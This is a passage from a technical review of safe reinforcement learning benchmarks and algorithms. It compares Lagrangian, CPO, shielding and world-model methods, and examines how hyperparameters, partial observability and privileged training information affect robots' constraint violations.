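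Even with ten seeds, many of the wins in CRAX are uncertain. In 10 of the 24 cases, the winner's reward was less than 10% above that of the next safe algorithm. P3O beat PPOSauté by 9,137 to 9,095 on level 1 of Pathway, a task where the uncertainty is around 30%. FOCOPS won by much wider margins on Push, earning 40.5 at level 2 against 10.9 for the next safe algorithm.

### One setting, three times the reward

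The main weakness of those wins on Push lies in the PPO settings, and more seeds would not have revealed it. CRAX took its settings from Brax, an earlier simulator, where researchers had tuned them for walking robots without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues varied these settings one at a time on three level 1 tasks, with three seeds each. The table shows the effect of the clip range on Push after 300 million steps.

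| Algorithm | Reward, clip 0.3 | Reward, clip 0.1 | Cost, clip 0.3 | Cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS scored 50.3 in the same sweep. It easily beats the three PPO-based algorithms with the inherited clip range but loses to all of them with the smaller one. Those three also score almost the same with the smaller clip range, so their different ways of penalising cost have little effect there. The main comparison used a clip range of 0.3.

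The clip range is unrelated to safety. Settings of the constraint method, such as the learning rate of λ, changed rewards much less, by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Costs hardly changed. On Goal and Push, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one tested configuration.

Published rankings by final safety should be more reliable than rankings by reward, at least for algorithms that adjust a penalty weight. No one has rerun the older comparisons with equal tuning and enough seeds, so nobody knows how many would hold. CPO's large violations in the 2019 study are too consistent across tasks to be explained by the choice of seeds, although different settings might have reduced them. The low returns of the Lagrangian methods in the same study are less reliable, since a single unsuitable setting reduced PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push by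 about two thirds. Differences of a few percent between related algorithms, measured with three seeds, probably wouldn't hold in such a rerun.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. It cites evidence that the best settings and the resulting rankings vary widely between environments.

### SafeRL-Kit and a shared base learner

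Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, tested five safety methods on one base learner, TD3, which stores and reuses past experience. Their toolkit, SafeRL-Kit, includes a speed-limited ant, a pole to balance, a drone, a robot arm, a driving task and a version of PointGoal1 with larger hazards. They aimed for finished policies with no violations rather than safe training, but they recorded the cost rate throughout training and used five seeds.

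Two of the methods are closely related. The Lagrangian method has a single penalty weight, while FAC, the feasible actor-critic of Ma and colleagues, has one for each state. The table shows the percentage of training steps that were unsafe.

| Task | TD3, no constraint | Lagrangian | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 62.56 | 8.01 | 1.85 |
| Balancing a pole | 20.01 | 9.05 | 2.07 |
| Drone path | 42.22 | 12.18 | 11.92 |
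| Safety Gym | 12.80 | 4.31 | 3.97 |
| Robot arm | 12.35 | 10.37 | 4.28 |
| Driving | 6.22 | 2.33 | 1.30 |

FAC took about a quarter as many unsafe steps on the first two tasks. On the drone and Safety Gym tasks, the difference was within the margin of error, and FAC's return in Safety Gym was lower, at 9.66 against 12.28. Because the methods used the same learner, this comparison is better evidence about the penalty weight than most. It is still imperfect because FAC also updated its weight on a different schedule.

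The study's own method, USL, trains the policy with a large fixed penalty for predicted violations and then corrects each action in up to 20 small steps before the robot carries it out. It had the lowest training cost rate on four of the tasks above and tied with FAC on driving. The corrections made each decision take about five times as long.

SafeRL-Kit also gives clear examples of algorithms whose safety during training differed from that of their finished policies. Recovery RL hands control to a separate cautious policy when it predicts danger. On the pole-balancing task, its finished policy was unsafe on only 0.10% of steps, but the agent had been unsafe on 16.63% of steps during training, not far below TD3's 20.01%. One likely reason is that Recovery RL spent the first fifth of training learning to predict danger without acting on the predictions. In Safety Gym, an action-correction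 method called Safety Layer more than halved violations during training, but its finished policy was nearly as unsafe as TD3's.

Zhang and colleagues found that both Lagrangian methods depended heavily on the learning rate of the penalty weight, and recommended setting that rate much lower than the policy's. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page similarly warns that a starting value or learning rate that is too high can hold down the reward, and one that is too low can let the agent violate the constraint. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also stresses how much results depend on the weight.

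In CRAX, raising PPO-Lagrangian's learning rate for λ from 3 to 30 had little effect on its final cost, which stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 on Goal and Push. But the sweep recorded only final costs, and a run of 500 million steps gives even a badly adjusted λ time to settle. The learning rate could still have made a large difference to violations early in training.

### The same algorithm in different code

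Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained single-agent algorithms on 20 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with obstacles or boundaries and six with speed limits, using SafePO, a library they released with the suite. The speed-limit tasks were fairly easy, and most algorithms met the cost limit on most of them. Results varied much more on the other 20, where layouts vary more. According to their published costs, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14 of those 20, more than any other algorithm, while FOCOPS met it on only seven.

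CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit on 8. Their average costs were also close, at 1.32 and 1.23 times the limit. In 2019, CPO's violation score had been more than 30 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Ray and colleagues counted only the cost above the limit and divided it by PPO's excess. But such a large gap should still be visible if it were a stable property of the two algorithms. The gap shrank mostly because TRPO-Lagrangian did worse than in 2019.

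Differences in code may be part of the explanation. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with other implementations of the same algorithms, including the one OpenAI released with Safety Gym. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in SafePO, at 1.50 times the limit, but stayed within it in OpenAI's code, at 0.77 times. FOCOPS differed even more on CarButton1, with a cost of 1.21 times the limit in SafePO and 6.02 times in its original code. Each figure comes from only a few seeds, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

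Tomilin and colleagues similarly compared CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium by running PPO-Lagrangian on the same ant task with ten seeds. In both, the reward approached 3,000 and the cost settled around 25. The CRAX version learned in about half as many steps and overshot the cost limit less, so the two versions differed in how much harm the agent did before reaching similar final results.

Ji and colleagues found that during training, PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO both far above and far below the limit. The PID version spent less time far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did, which agrees with the CRAX results.

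### Fewest violations for CPO

Sauer's (2025) master's thesis at Saarland University, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reached a nearly opposite ranking. Sauer compared PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO with three algorithms that use a separate part to correct or reject unsafe actions. SEditor trains a second policy to edit the first policy's actions. SPICE learns a model of the environment and uses it to replace actions that would break the rules within the next few steps. SPICE-CSC also learns a model but rejects actions that a separate network rates as too dangerous.

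Sauer changed the Safety-Gymnasium tasks considerably. An episode ended at the first violation, the robot had 64 natural lidar readings instead of 16 pseudo-lidar bins, and there were fewer obstacles. The limit became a 39.4% probability of a violation in each episode. Over 1,000-step episodes, that is about one violation per 2,000 steps, so an agent exactly at the limit for all 10 million steps of a run would have about 5,000 violations. The table shows the average number of violations over five seeds. The last two tasks are simple driving tasks with a fixed obstacle, no lidar, a 1% limit and runs of 5 million steps.

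| Task | CPO | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SEditor | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 3,078 | 6,152 | 6,134 | 4,905 | – |
| PointGoal1 | 2,992 | 6,638 | 5,873 | 4,699 | – |
| PointGoal2 | 4,357 | 4,720 | 16,326 | 5,482 | – |
| PointPush1 | 2,604 | 3,234 | 2,637 | 4,328 | – |
| CarRacing | 1,439 | 60,529 | 31,280 | 778 | 47 |
| MidObstacle | 1,140 | 61,421 | 61,343 | 2,056 | 29 |

CPO had the fewest violations on all four lidar tasks, although its lead over PPO-Lagrangian on PointPush1 is far smaller than the variation between seeds. PPO-Lagrangian had more than three times as many violations as plain PPO on PointGoal2, which is strange because it is designed as PPO with a safety constraint.

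Sauer suggests that PPO did relatively well because episodes ended at the first violation. A robot that enters a hazard can earn no more reward in that episode, so even an agent that ignores costs has a reason to avoid hazards.

Sauer blames PPO-Lagrangian's failure on the limits of combining reward and cost with a simple Lagrangian. The evidence is that its cost on PointGoal1 stayed around 0.5 whether the limit was 0.394, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. But this could also happen if the Lagrangian weight on cost hardly changed during training. Each episode ended at the first violation, so its cost could never exceed 1, and the measured cost was only about 0.1 above the original limit. With the update rule OmniSafe documents and a learning rate of 0.001, which is within the range Sauer searched, the weight would grow by only about 0.05 over a run's 500 updates. That would have little effect next to returns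 of several points per episode. Publishing the weight's value during training would show whether this happened.

If the weight had no effect, PPO-Lagrangian would behave like PPO, so an ineffective weight can't explain the 16,326 violations on PointGoal2. However, Sauer tuned the two algorithms separately, so their learning rates may have been quite different.

SPICE and SPICE-CSC have no results on the lidar tasks because their environment model couldn't learn from lidar. The model fits curves to the data in pieces, and Sauer found that this method had trouble at the edge of the range of possible readings. A natural lidar ray that hits nothing returns exactly 0, so in a sparse arena most readings are at that edge. SPICE normally filters out such readings, which left it with no data. Sauer turned off the filter, added a little noise to the zeros and made the model smoother, but training still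 eventually failed. This failure involved one kind of model and one kind of sensor reading, so it is weak evidence about whether other models could learn from lidar.

On the two driving tasks, SPICE had far fewer violations than any other algorithm. Sauer attributes this to SPICE practicing inside its model, which reduces its need for real experience. But no algorithm reached the goal in CarRacing, including SPICE, which learned only to keep away from the obstacle.

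### Where the studies conflict

The studies all find that no algorithm is best on every task and that plain Lagrangian methods repeatedly go above and below the constraint limit. Most also find that these methods finish near it. *GUARD* ranks Lagrangian methods safest and CPO-based ones second, as Ray and colleagues did. Its results vary by robot, and Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

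Sauer's ranking conflicts with this one, but it comes from a different problem, in which the episode ends at the first violation. The cost therefore measures the chance of an accident instead of time spent in danger, and every algorithm has an added incentive to avoid violations. CPO may be better suited to this problem, or its small steps may have worked well with the settings Sauer chose. None of the experiments shows which explanation is correct.

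Sauté's results are more puzzling. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced the method, reports an average cost of 0.22 during training on a Car Goal task, against 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian, with nearly the same return. In CRAX, however, PPOSauté had a cost of 94 on level 1 of Point Goal. The discount factor for the cost budget may explain the gap. CRAX used 0.99, which gives almost no weight to costs more than a few hundred steps ahead. An agent with a cost of 94 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of only about 9. If CRAX compares that figure with a budget of 25, the agent is well within its budget and has no incentive to reduce its cost. The tuning results fit this explanation, since a discount factor of 0.999 cut the cost to 0.2, though the reward also fell below zero.

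The same paper found no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian even after a lot of tuning, while Stooke et al., Ji et al. and Tomilin et al. all found that PID control reduced violations during training. Its averages on Car Goal, 13.72 for PID and 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian, are consistent with those studies. The benefit is probably real but dependent on how badly the plain method oscillates on a given task.

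A ranking can't show which part of an algorithm caused its result, because the algorithms usually differ in several parts. In Sauer's thesis, SEditor earned 20 to 30% more reward than the others on most lidar tasks. But it also had larger networks, reused old experience and came from a different code library, and Sauer acknowledges that these differences could explain the gap.

Giving every algorithm the same base learner removes some of the differences. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds every algorithm on SAC to isolate the effect of the safety mechanism. But shared settings can favour one algorithm over another. In CRAX, quadrupling the bonus for random actions from 0.005 to 0.02 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O on Push to between 70 and 75, and lowered FOCOPS's from 50 to 29. Either value produces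 a clear winner. Tuning each algorithm separately avoids this problem, but the result then also depends on how much effort went into each one. Sauer gave every algorithm the same 96 hours per lidar task, and the slower ones completed fewer trials.

In CRAX, FOCOPS did very well when a simple robot had to find its way among hazards, but barely learned when a robot had to walk. A ranking doesn't explain this difference, which could come from the algorithm's update rule, its settings or something about the joint information it gets from a walking robot. Finding the cause would require experiments that change one of these at a time.

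## What happens when the agent sees only part of the situation

Researchers can find out where an agent's violations come from by changing what it senses while keeping the algorithm fixed. Under partial observability, a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce the same observation. An agent that reacts only to its current observation must treat both the same way, however it handles the constraint.

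### One reading, two situations

Suppose a robot's path crosses that of a moving obstacle. The robot's distance sensor, like Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar, gives the same reading whether the obstacle is approaching or leaving, and the two cases are equally likely. Proceeding earns a reward of 1 either way, but incurs a cost of 1 only if the obstacle is approaching. Waiting has no reward or cost. The cost limit is 0.25 per encounter.

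An agent without memory can only choose how often to proceed when it gets this reading. If it proceeds with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* and its expected cost is *p*/2, so the cost limit allows *p* = 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. An agent that can tell which way the obstacle is moving gets the same expected reward at zero cost by proceeding whenever the obstacle is leaving. It can also proceed in half of its encounters with approaching obstacles without exceeding the limit, which adds 0.25 and brings its expected reward to 0.75.

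If no cost is allowed, the agent without memory always has to wait and earns 0, while the other agent still earns 0.5. For any limit *d* between 0 and 0.5, the best possible rewards are

$$R_{\text{no memory}} = 2d \qquad\qquad R_{\text{direction known}} = 0.5 + d$$

The gap is 0.5 − *d*, so missing information does the most damage under the strictest limits. A sensor adequate for an agent allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode may be useless for one allowed almost none.

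The robot could work out whether an obstacle is approaching or moving away by keeping one earlier reading. If the sensor reads 1 − *D*/3 for an object *D* metres away, it reads 0.70 for an obstacle at 0.9 metres. One step later, it reads 0.71 if the obstacle is 3 centimetres closer and 0.69 if it is 3 centimetres farther away. The robot also has to subtract the effect of its own movement, which it can do using its speed sensor. But the policies in the 2019 Safety Gym comparison used only the current observation, so they couldn't compare two readings.

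### Cost estimates, penalty weights and filters

A network that uses only this reading to predict the cost of proceeding will learn to output 0.5. This is the average cost, but it is wrong in every encounter because the true cost is always either 0 or 1. More training data doesn't help, because the data contain both outcomes for the same input.

The missing information also changes the penalty weight a Lagrangian method needs. With a weight of λ = 1.5, an agent that knows the direction waits for every approaching obstacle, because proceeding would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and its cost is 0. For an agent without memory, proceeding is worth 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, so it always proceeds and has a cost of 0.5, twice the limit. The weight then rises until it passes 2, after which the agent always waits. During training, the cost is likely to swing between 0.5 and 0. If the limit is zero, the weight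 stays above 2 and the robot never crosses the path. This is one way a Lagrangian method can end up safe but with a very low return.

Action filters have the same problem. A filter that blocks any action with a predicted cost above 0.4 blocks every attempt to proceed, and one with a threshold of 0.6 blocks none. No threshold separates obstacles that are approaching from those that are moving away.

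The ceiling of 2*d* comes from the observation, so using the same base learner doesn't remove it. PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O are all built on PPO and would face the same ceiling with the same sensor. They could still get quite different scores, because one might repeatedly go above and below the limit while another stops moving. A ranking based on those scores could change if the robot got a better sensor.

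Cost estimates caused a similar failure in the development of Safe SLAC, an algorithm that learns from camera images. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, first tried adjusting the penalty weight with a network's cost predictions. These were so biased that the agent could not learn a safe policy, and standard bias-reduction techniques didn't help. Switching to the real cost of each training episode worked.

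Hogewind and colleagues blame the bias on strong partial observability, learning from stored experience, and training the network partly on its own predictions, but they didn't test these separately. In the obstacle example, the estimate is right on average, so ambiguity alone wouldn't push the penalty weight in the wrong direction. Partial observability probably made the predictions harder to learn, and one of the other two causes turned the resulting errors into a bias.

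### Missing information or harder perception

An agent may do worse with a camera than with lidar because the image lacks information the agent needs, or because the information is there but hard to learn from. A bigger network or more training can help with the second problem, but neither can recover information the camera never recorded.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) isolated the effect of missing information in an experiment with a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax had to stay at or below 72°C. They trained two versions of a latent world model, a network that compresses observations into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how the robot's actions change them. One version received only ordinary colour images, and the other also received infrared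 images. With each version, a safety filter was supposed to take over and lift the pan before the wax overheated. It did so in all 20 trials with infrared, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each sensor reveals about safety. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the encoded observation whether the current situation was safe, and calculated how much of the uncertainty this removed:

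$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

*Y* is the safe-or-unsafe label, *X* is the observation, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A score of 0 means that the observation gives no information about the label, and 1 means that it fully determines the label. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling any.

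| Task | Colour camera | Other sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating wax | 0.22 | 0.80 (infrared) | 0.85 |
| Spilling rice | 0.96 | 0.22 (touch) | 0.97 |

Ordinary accuracy would have hidden most of the problem with the wax. The classifier was right 87% of the time with the colour camera and 97% with infrared, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.22 and 0.80. Most moments were safe, so a classifier that nearly always predicted "safe" would also have been accurate.

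The rice task separates detecting a violation from predicting one. The camera clearly shows spilled rice, but it can't show whether a closed bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with a touch sensor assigned a probability that low to only one such movement. Safety Gym's cost signal has the same limitation as the camera, since it registers a violation only once it has happened.

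An agent can also struggle when it sees the whole situation but has not learned to interpret it, as in the island gridworld. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* trained an agent on an image of the entire board, with and without an extra number giving the distance to the nearest water, which could already be worked out from the image. Without the number, the agent learned to expect low rewards everywhere and shuffled between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended, apparently because early accidents had taught it to avoid almost everything before it learned what water looks like. With the number, it explored much more of the island and learned the best route.

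Most comparisons of sensors mix the two effects. The same paper trained CPO on PointGoal1 with lidar, a depth camera and a colour camera, using a cost limit of 10 per episode. It also tested a version of CPO that adds a learned safety estimate to the agent's observation. A second network learns from all stored experience to predict how many steps remain before the next unsafe one.

| Sensor | CPO: return | CPO: cost rate | With safety estimate: return | With safety estimate: cost rate |
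|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 | 0.0161 | 11.63 | 0.0149 |
| Depth camera | 3.78 | 0.0191 | 9.44 | 0.0166 |
| Colour camera | 2.54 | 0.0200 | 8.13 | 0.0170 |

CPO had about a quarter more unsafe steps during training with the colour camera than with lidar, and well under half the return. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning from images. That explanation is plausible and fits the large gains from the safety estimate, which adds no new sensor. But the camera agents also had less information, because a camera on the robot covers only part of its surroundings, while lidar covers the full circle.

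The safety estimate reduced violations less than the published percentages suggest. The paper gives reductions of 20%, 27% and 30% for the three sensors, but these match the drop in the part of the cost rate above the limit. The full cost rate fell by 7%, 13% and 15%.

CRAX provides a better test because it has two camera positions. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS with ten seeds each on three kinds of observation: the usual sensor readings, images from a camera on the robot, and images from a camera outside it. All images were 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight level 1 tasks, no algorithm learned anything meaningful from images. On the other three, every algorithm earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from sensor readings, and still less from the outside camera. With the outside camera, none of them learned to push the box in Point Push.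 Images also made the cost limit harder to meet, most of all those from the outside camera.

The outside camera generally shows more of the scene, looking down on the robot at an angle in Point Goal and staying fixed over the arena in Point Circle. If missing information were the main problem, agents using this camera should have done better than those using the one on the robot. They didn't, which suggests that perception is the larger difficulty in CRAX. Some information may still be missing, because small images can lose details and an outside view makes the agent work out which way the robot is facing. The constraint methods can't be the whole explanation, because plain PPO lost reward too.

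### Better sensors and memory

A better sensor can supply information the agent is missing. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) tests its action-editing algorithm, SEditor, on 12 Safety Gym tasks with a limit of one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of what the standard tests allow. These experiments needed a better sensor, so the paper replaces the 16-bin pseudo-lidar with a natural lidar that traces 64 rays.

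Yu and colleagues argue that never touching an object is an ill-posed problem when the robot has blind spots, mainly about the object's shape. Pseudo-lidar measures the distance to an object's centre, whereas natural lidar measures the distance to its surface. A square block with sides of 20 centimetres extends 10 centimetres from its centre towards a face, but about 14 towards a corner. A robot that knows only where the centre is can't tell which of these distances it has to clear. Under a generous limit on violations, it can still brush a few corners.

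Even with the better sensor's 64 rays, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the limit on all 12 tasks. SEditor and SAC-Lagrangian came much closer to meeting it. Every algorithm in the main comparison had the new lidar, so the results don't show how much it contributed. Natural lidar also loses information when one object hides another. A finer sensor gives the network more inputs to learn from, and on a physical robot it costs money.

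Physical sensors also break. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020), introduced simulated tasks in which sensors can freeze or drop out, which Safety Gym's standard sensors never do.

Memory can recover information the agent has already seen. Safe SLAC keeps a latent state and updates it at every step from the new image, the last action and the previous latent state. During training, the network learns to predict the next image, the reward and the cost from this state, so the state has to retain whatever those predictions need. The policy and the cost estimator then use the latent state in place of the raw image.

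Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on the six recommended Safety Gym environments, with only the robot's camera images as input and three seeds. Most of the final policies met the limit of 25, with competitive returns. On PointGoal2, they compared a policy whose memory was the latent state, which summarises the whole episode, with one whose memory was a short window of recent images and actions. Both were safe by the end of training, but the latent-state policy earned more reward.

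This comparison is between a long memory and a short one. It doesn't include a version of Safe SLAC without memory, so it doesn't show how much memory itself reduces violations. It also covers a single task, and the costs come from test episodes. Safe SLAC begins training with 60,000 steps of random actions to collect data for its model. That is equivalent to 60 full episodes without protection, a substantial amount for safe exploration.

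On PointPush1, Safe SLAC stayed safe but hardly learned the task. Hogewind and colleagues point out that the box blocks the camera while the robot is pushing it, so the robot has to remember where the hazards are. Algorithms that used lidar did much better, which supports this explanation.

A later result suggests that an agent can overcome the blocked view. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent whose finished policy also relied only on the robot's camera. It scored 15.6 on PointPush1 with an average cost of 0.4, while CPO scored 4.8 with ordinary sensor readings. The two camera experiments used different suites and lengths of training, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the images from before and during the push evidently contain enough information to do the task, and Safe SLAC failed to extract or retain it.

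### Extra information during training

Unlike Safe SLAC's agent, PIGDreamer's agent had access during training to privileged information, which is data that the finished policy will not receive. A simulator can supply the exact positions of the goal and the hazards at no extra cost, and a laboratory can fit a robot with sensors that would be too expensive to install on every copy.

PIGDreamer trains two world models side by side, one on camera images and one on privileged information. The networks that predict rewards and costs use both. Training also pulls the camera model's latent state towards one computed from both the image and the privileged information, so that the camera model learns to infer hidden facts from images. After training, only the camera model and the policy remain.

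Huang and colleagues compared this with other ways of using privileged information. They used three tasks from the GUARD suite, in which a four-legged or humanoid robot has to reach a goal. All five methods in the table build on Dreamer, a family of algorithms that train a policy inside a world model. The figures are averages over the three tasks.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Training time (hours) |
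|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer, no privileged information | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 |
| Distillation from a privileged teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 | 21.5 |
| Informed-Dreamer | 3.27 | 4.43 | 16.5 |
| Scaffolder | 3.38 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 |

PIGDreamer earned more than twice SafeDreamer's reward and took 28% more training time, but its average cost was slightly higher. On these tasks, privileged information improved the agent's performance without making it safer. Every method's average cost was more than twice the limit of 2 that the researchers used in their Safety-Gymnasium tests, mainly because of the humanoid. These costs are for trained policies, and violations during training may have been quite different.

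Distillation, in which a policy that receives only images learns to copy a teacher with full information, did worse than using no privileged information at all. The obstacle example shows how this can happen. With no cost allowed, a teacher given the obstacle's direction proceeds only when the obstacle is leaving, and never has an accident. The student isn't given the direction, so in its data the teacher proceeds half of the time after the same reading. If the student copies this, it also proceeds half of the time, but regardless of direction, so its expected cost is 0.25, which exceeds the limit of zero.

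Privileged information also failed to help on PointButton1, where gremlins move around the buttons, even when Huang and colleagues gave it to the agent directly. They conclude that the information adds nothing useful on a task with moving objects. One possible reason is that it included the obstacles' positions but not their velocities, and only velocity matters in the obstacle example.

The paper also concludes from a theorem that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. The proof shows that the best achievable reward is at least as high when the agent knows the full state. The paper says the same holds for cost, but the proof relies on the agent choosing the action with the highest value, and no agent tries to maximise its cost. In the obstacle example, a policy of always proceeding has an average cost of 0.5 whether or not the agent knows the direction, so lacking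 that information doesn't lower the expected cost. Agents with poor information may well misjudge risk in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

Extra information during training clearly improved safety with the robot arm. Kim and colleagues trained a third version of their wax model, which received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. With this version's filter, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for the ordinary colour-camera version. The extra training can't have made the wax's temperature visible, and the encoded colour image still removed only about 15% of the uncertainty about safety.

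Training with infrared apparently taught the model the effect of lifting the pan. The ordinary colour-camera filter often took over early enough, but its learned emergency policy left the pan on the hotplate. The version trained with infrared but running without it had learned to lift the pan, but it still timed its interventions poorly. It took over at about 67°C on average, with a wide spread, while the filter with a working infrared camera waited until about 71°C. Without the infrared camera, the filter was therefore much more cautious than necessary.

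### Why model uncertainty is a poor warning

A model-based agent might try to protect itself by avoiding situations where its predictions are uncertain. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and see how much their predictions differ.

The obstacle example suggests why this can fail. Given enough data, every model learns that an obstacle with this reading is approaching half of the time. Their predictions match, so the measured uncertainty is close to zero, even though the chance of a collision is one half. Differences between the models' predictions mostly reveal a lack of data, but partial observability means that each observation lacks information.

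Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this in a simulated 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot had a 32-beam lidar, which measured distances but not the obstacles' velocities, and a collision ended the episode. At each step, a planner used a learned model to simulate 50 sequences of ten actions. It scored each sequence by how close it brought the robot to the goal, plus a penalty for risk, and carried out the first action of the best sequence. Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and changed only the measure of risk. The table shows the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

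| Weight of the risk penalty | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Penalising uncertainty was meant to reduce collisions, but the collision rate rose from 26% to 34%. Each figure comes from 200 episodes, so the increase could be partly chance, though it is much clearer that the penalty did not reduce collisions.

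Wang also measured the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the robot's distance from obstacles over about 50,000 states. It was 0.108 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. According to Wang, the model can predict a moving obstacle quite well once the lidar has detected it, so uncertainty is low where many collisions happen. Uncertainty is higher in open areas where the training data are sparse, and avoiding those areas can push the robot towards the obstacles.

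The alternatives in the table had advantages that make them look better than they would on a real robot. The distance measure used a map of the obstacles' current positions, which gives more information than the robot's own lidar would. Its success also isn't surprising, because it is nearly the definition of a collision. The learned predictor's reported accuracy is puzzling because, as the paper describes it, the predictor's inputs are the robot's position, heading, speed and action. They include nothing about the obstacles, which are in new random places in every episode.

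These problems don't affect the finding about uncertainty. Better prediction didn't help much either. When Wang trained one of the models on 16 times as much data, its prediction error fell by 70%, but the collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%. The evidence comes from one purpose-built environment, and Wang expects uncertainty to be more useful when the agent can observe everything. Anyone who wants to use uncertainty as a safety signal can first check in recorded episodes whether it is higher before accidents.

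### Blocking anything that might be unsafe

An agent that can't resolve an ambiguity can still act as if the worst case were true. Kim and colleagues did this in the rice task by making the robot stop at a lower predicted probability of a spill. They used 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that it would miss only about 12% of movements that cause spills. The camera-only model was so overconfident that its threshold had to be 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the model with a touch sensor.

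With these thresholds, both robots spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the robot with the touch sensor completed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only robot in 18%. The camera-only robot poured about equally often whether the bottle was full or empty, just as an agent without memory proceeds equally often past approaching and leaving obstacles. Calibration made it as safe as the robot with the touch sensor, but it had to refuse most of the harmless pours.

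A shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them, can offer a guarantee and remove some of this excess caution if it tracks beliefs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines such a shield with several deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The shield keeps a list of every state the environment could be in, given all observations and actions so far. After each step, it replaces the list with the states that could follow from those on it and that fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent will still have a way to reach the goal while avoiding all forbidden states, whatever it observes next.

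In the obstacle example, the list after the first reading contains both "approaching" and "leaving", so the shield blocks the robot from proceeding and the robot waits for a step. If the next reading shows that the distance has grown, the shield removes "approaching" from the list and lets the robot go. With no violations allowed, the robot can now earn close to 0.5, losing only the time spent waiting, while an agent without memory earns 0.

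A shield's guarantee holds from the first step of training, which makes shields especially suitable for safe exploration. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, shielded agents also often learned faster, because they spent no time on actions that would have ended badly. The researchers could phase out the shield after the initial training, and the agents kept their better performance. They also tried giving the agent the list of possible states without blocking any actions. This helped it learn, but it still made unsafe choices, because it had to discover through accidents which actions were dangerous in those states.

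A shield requires a model with a finite number of states and every transition that could happen, although not the probabilities. If the model omits a possible movement, such as an obstacle turning around, the safety guarantee no longer holds. If it includes movements that never happen, the shield may block safe actions. The computation can also grow exponentially with the size of the model. A Safety Gym robot has continuous positions and speeds, so it would need a simplified model before this kind of shield could work.

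## What happens when state variables move together

State variables are correlated when they tend to change together, so knowing one helps predict another. Observations in Safety Gym contain many such variables. According to *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), a Point robot receives 60 numbers, a Car 72 and a Doggo 104. When Point turns, the readings in all its lidar bins shift around the circle together. A robot's velocity at one step largely determines its position at the next. Doggo's four legs share one body, so a stumble changes many joint angles and velocities at once.

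An algorithm that looks at these variables one at a time can miss danger. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, combine distance and speed into a single safety index, which in its simplest form is

$$\phi = d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot d$$

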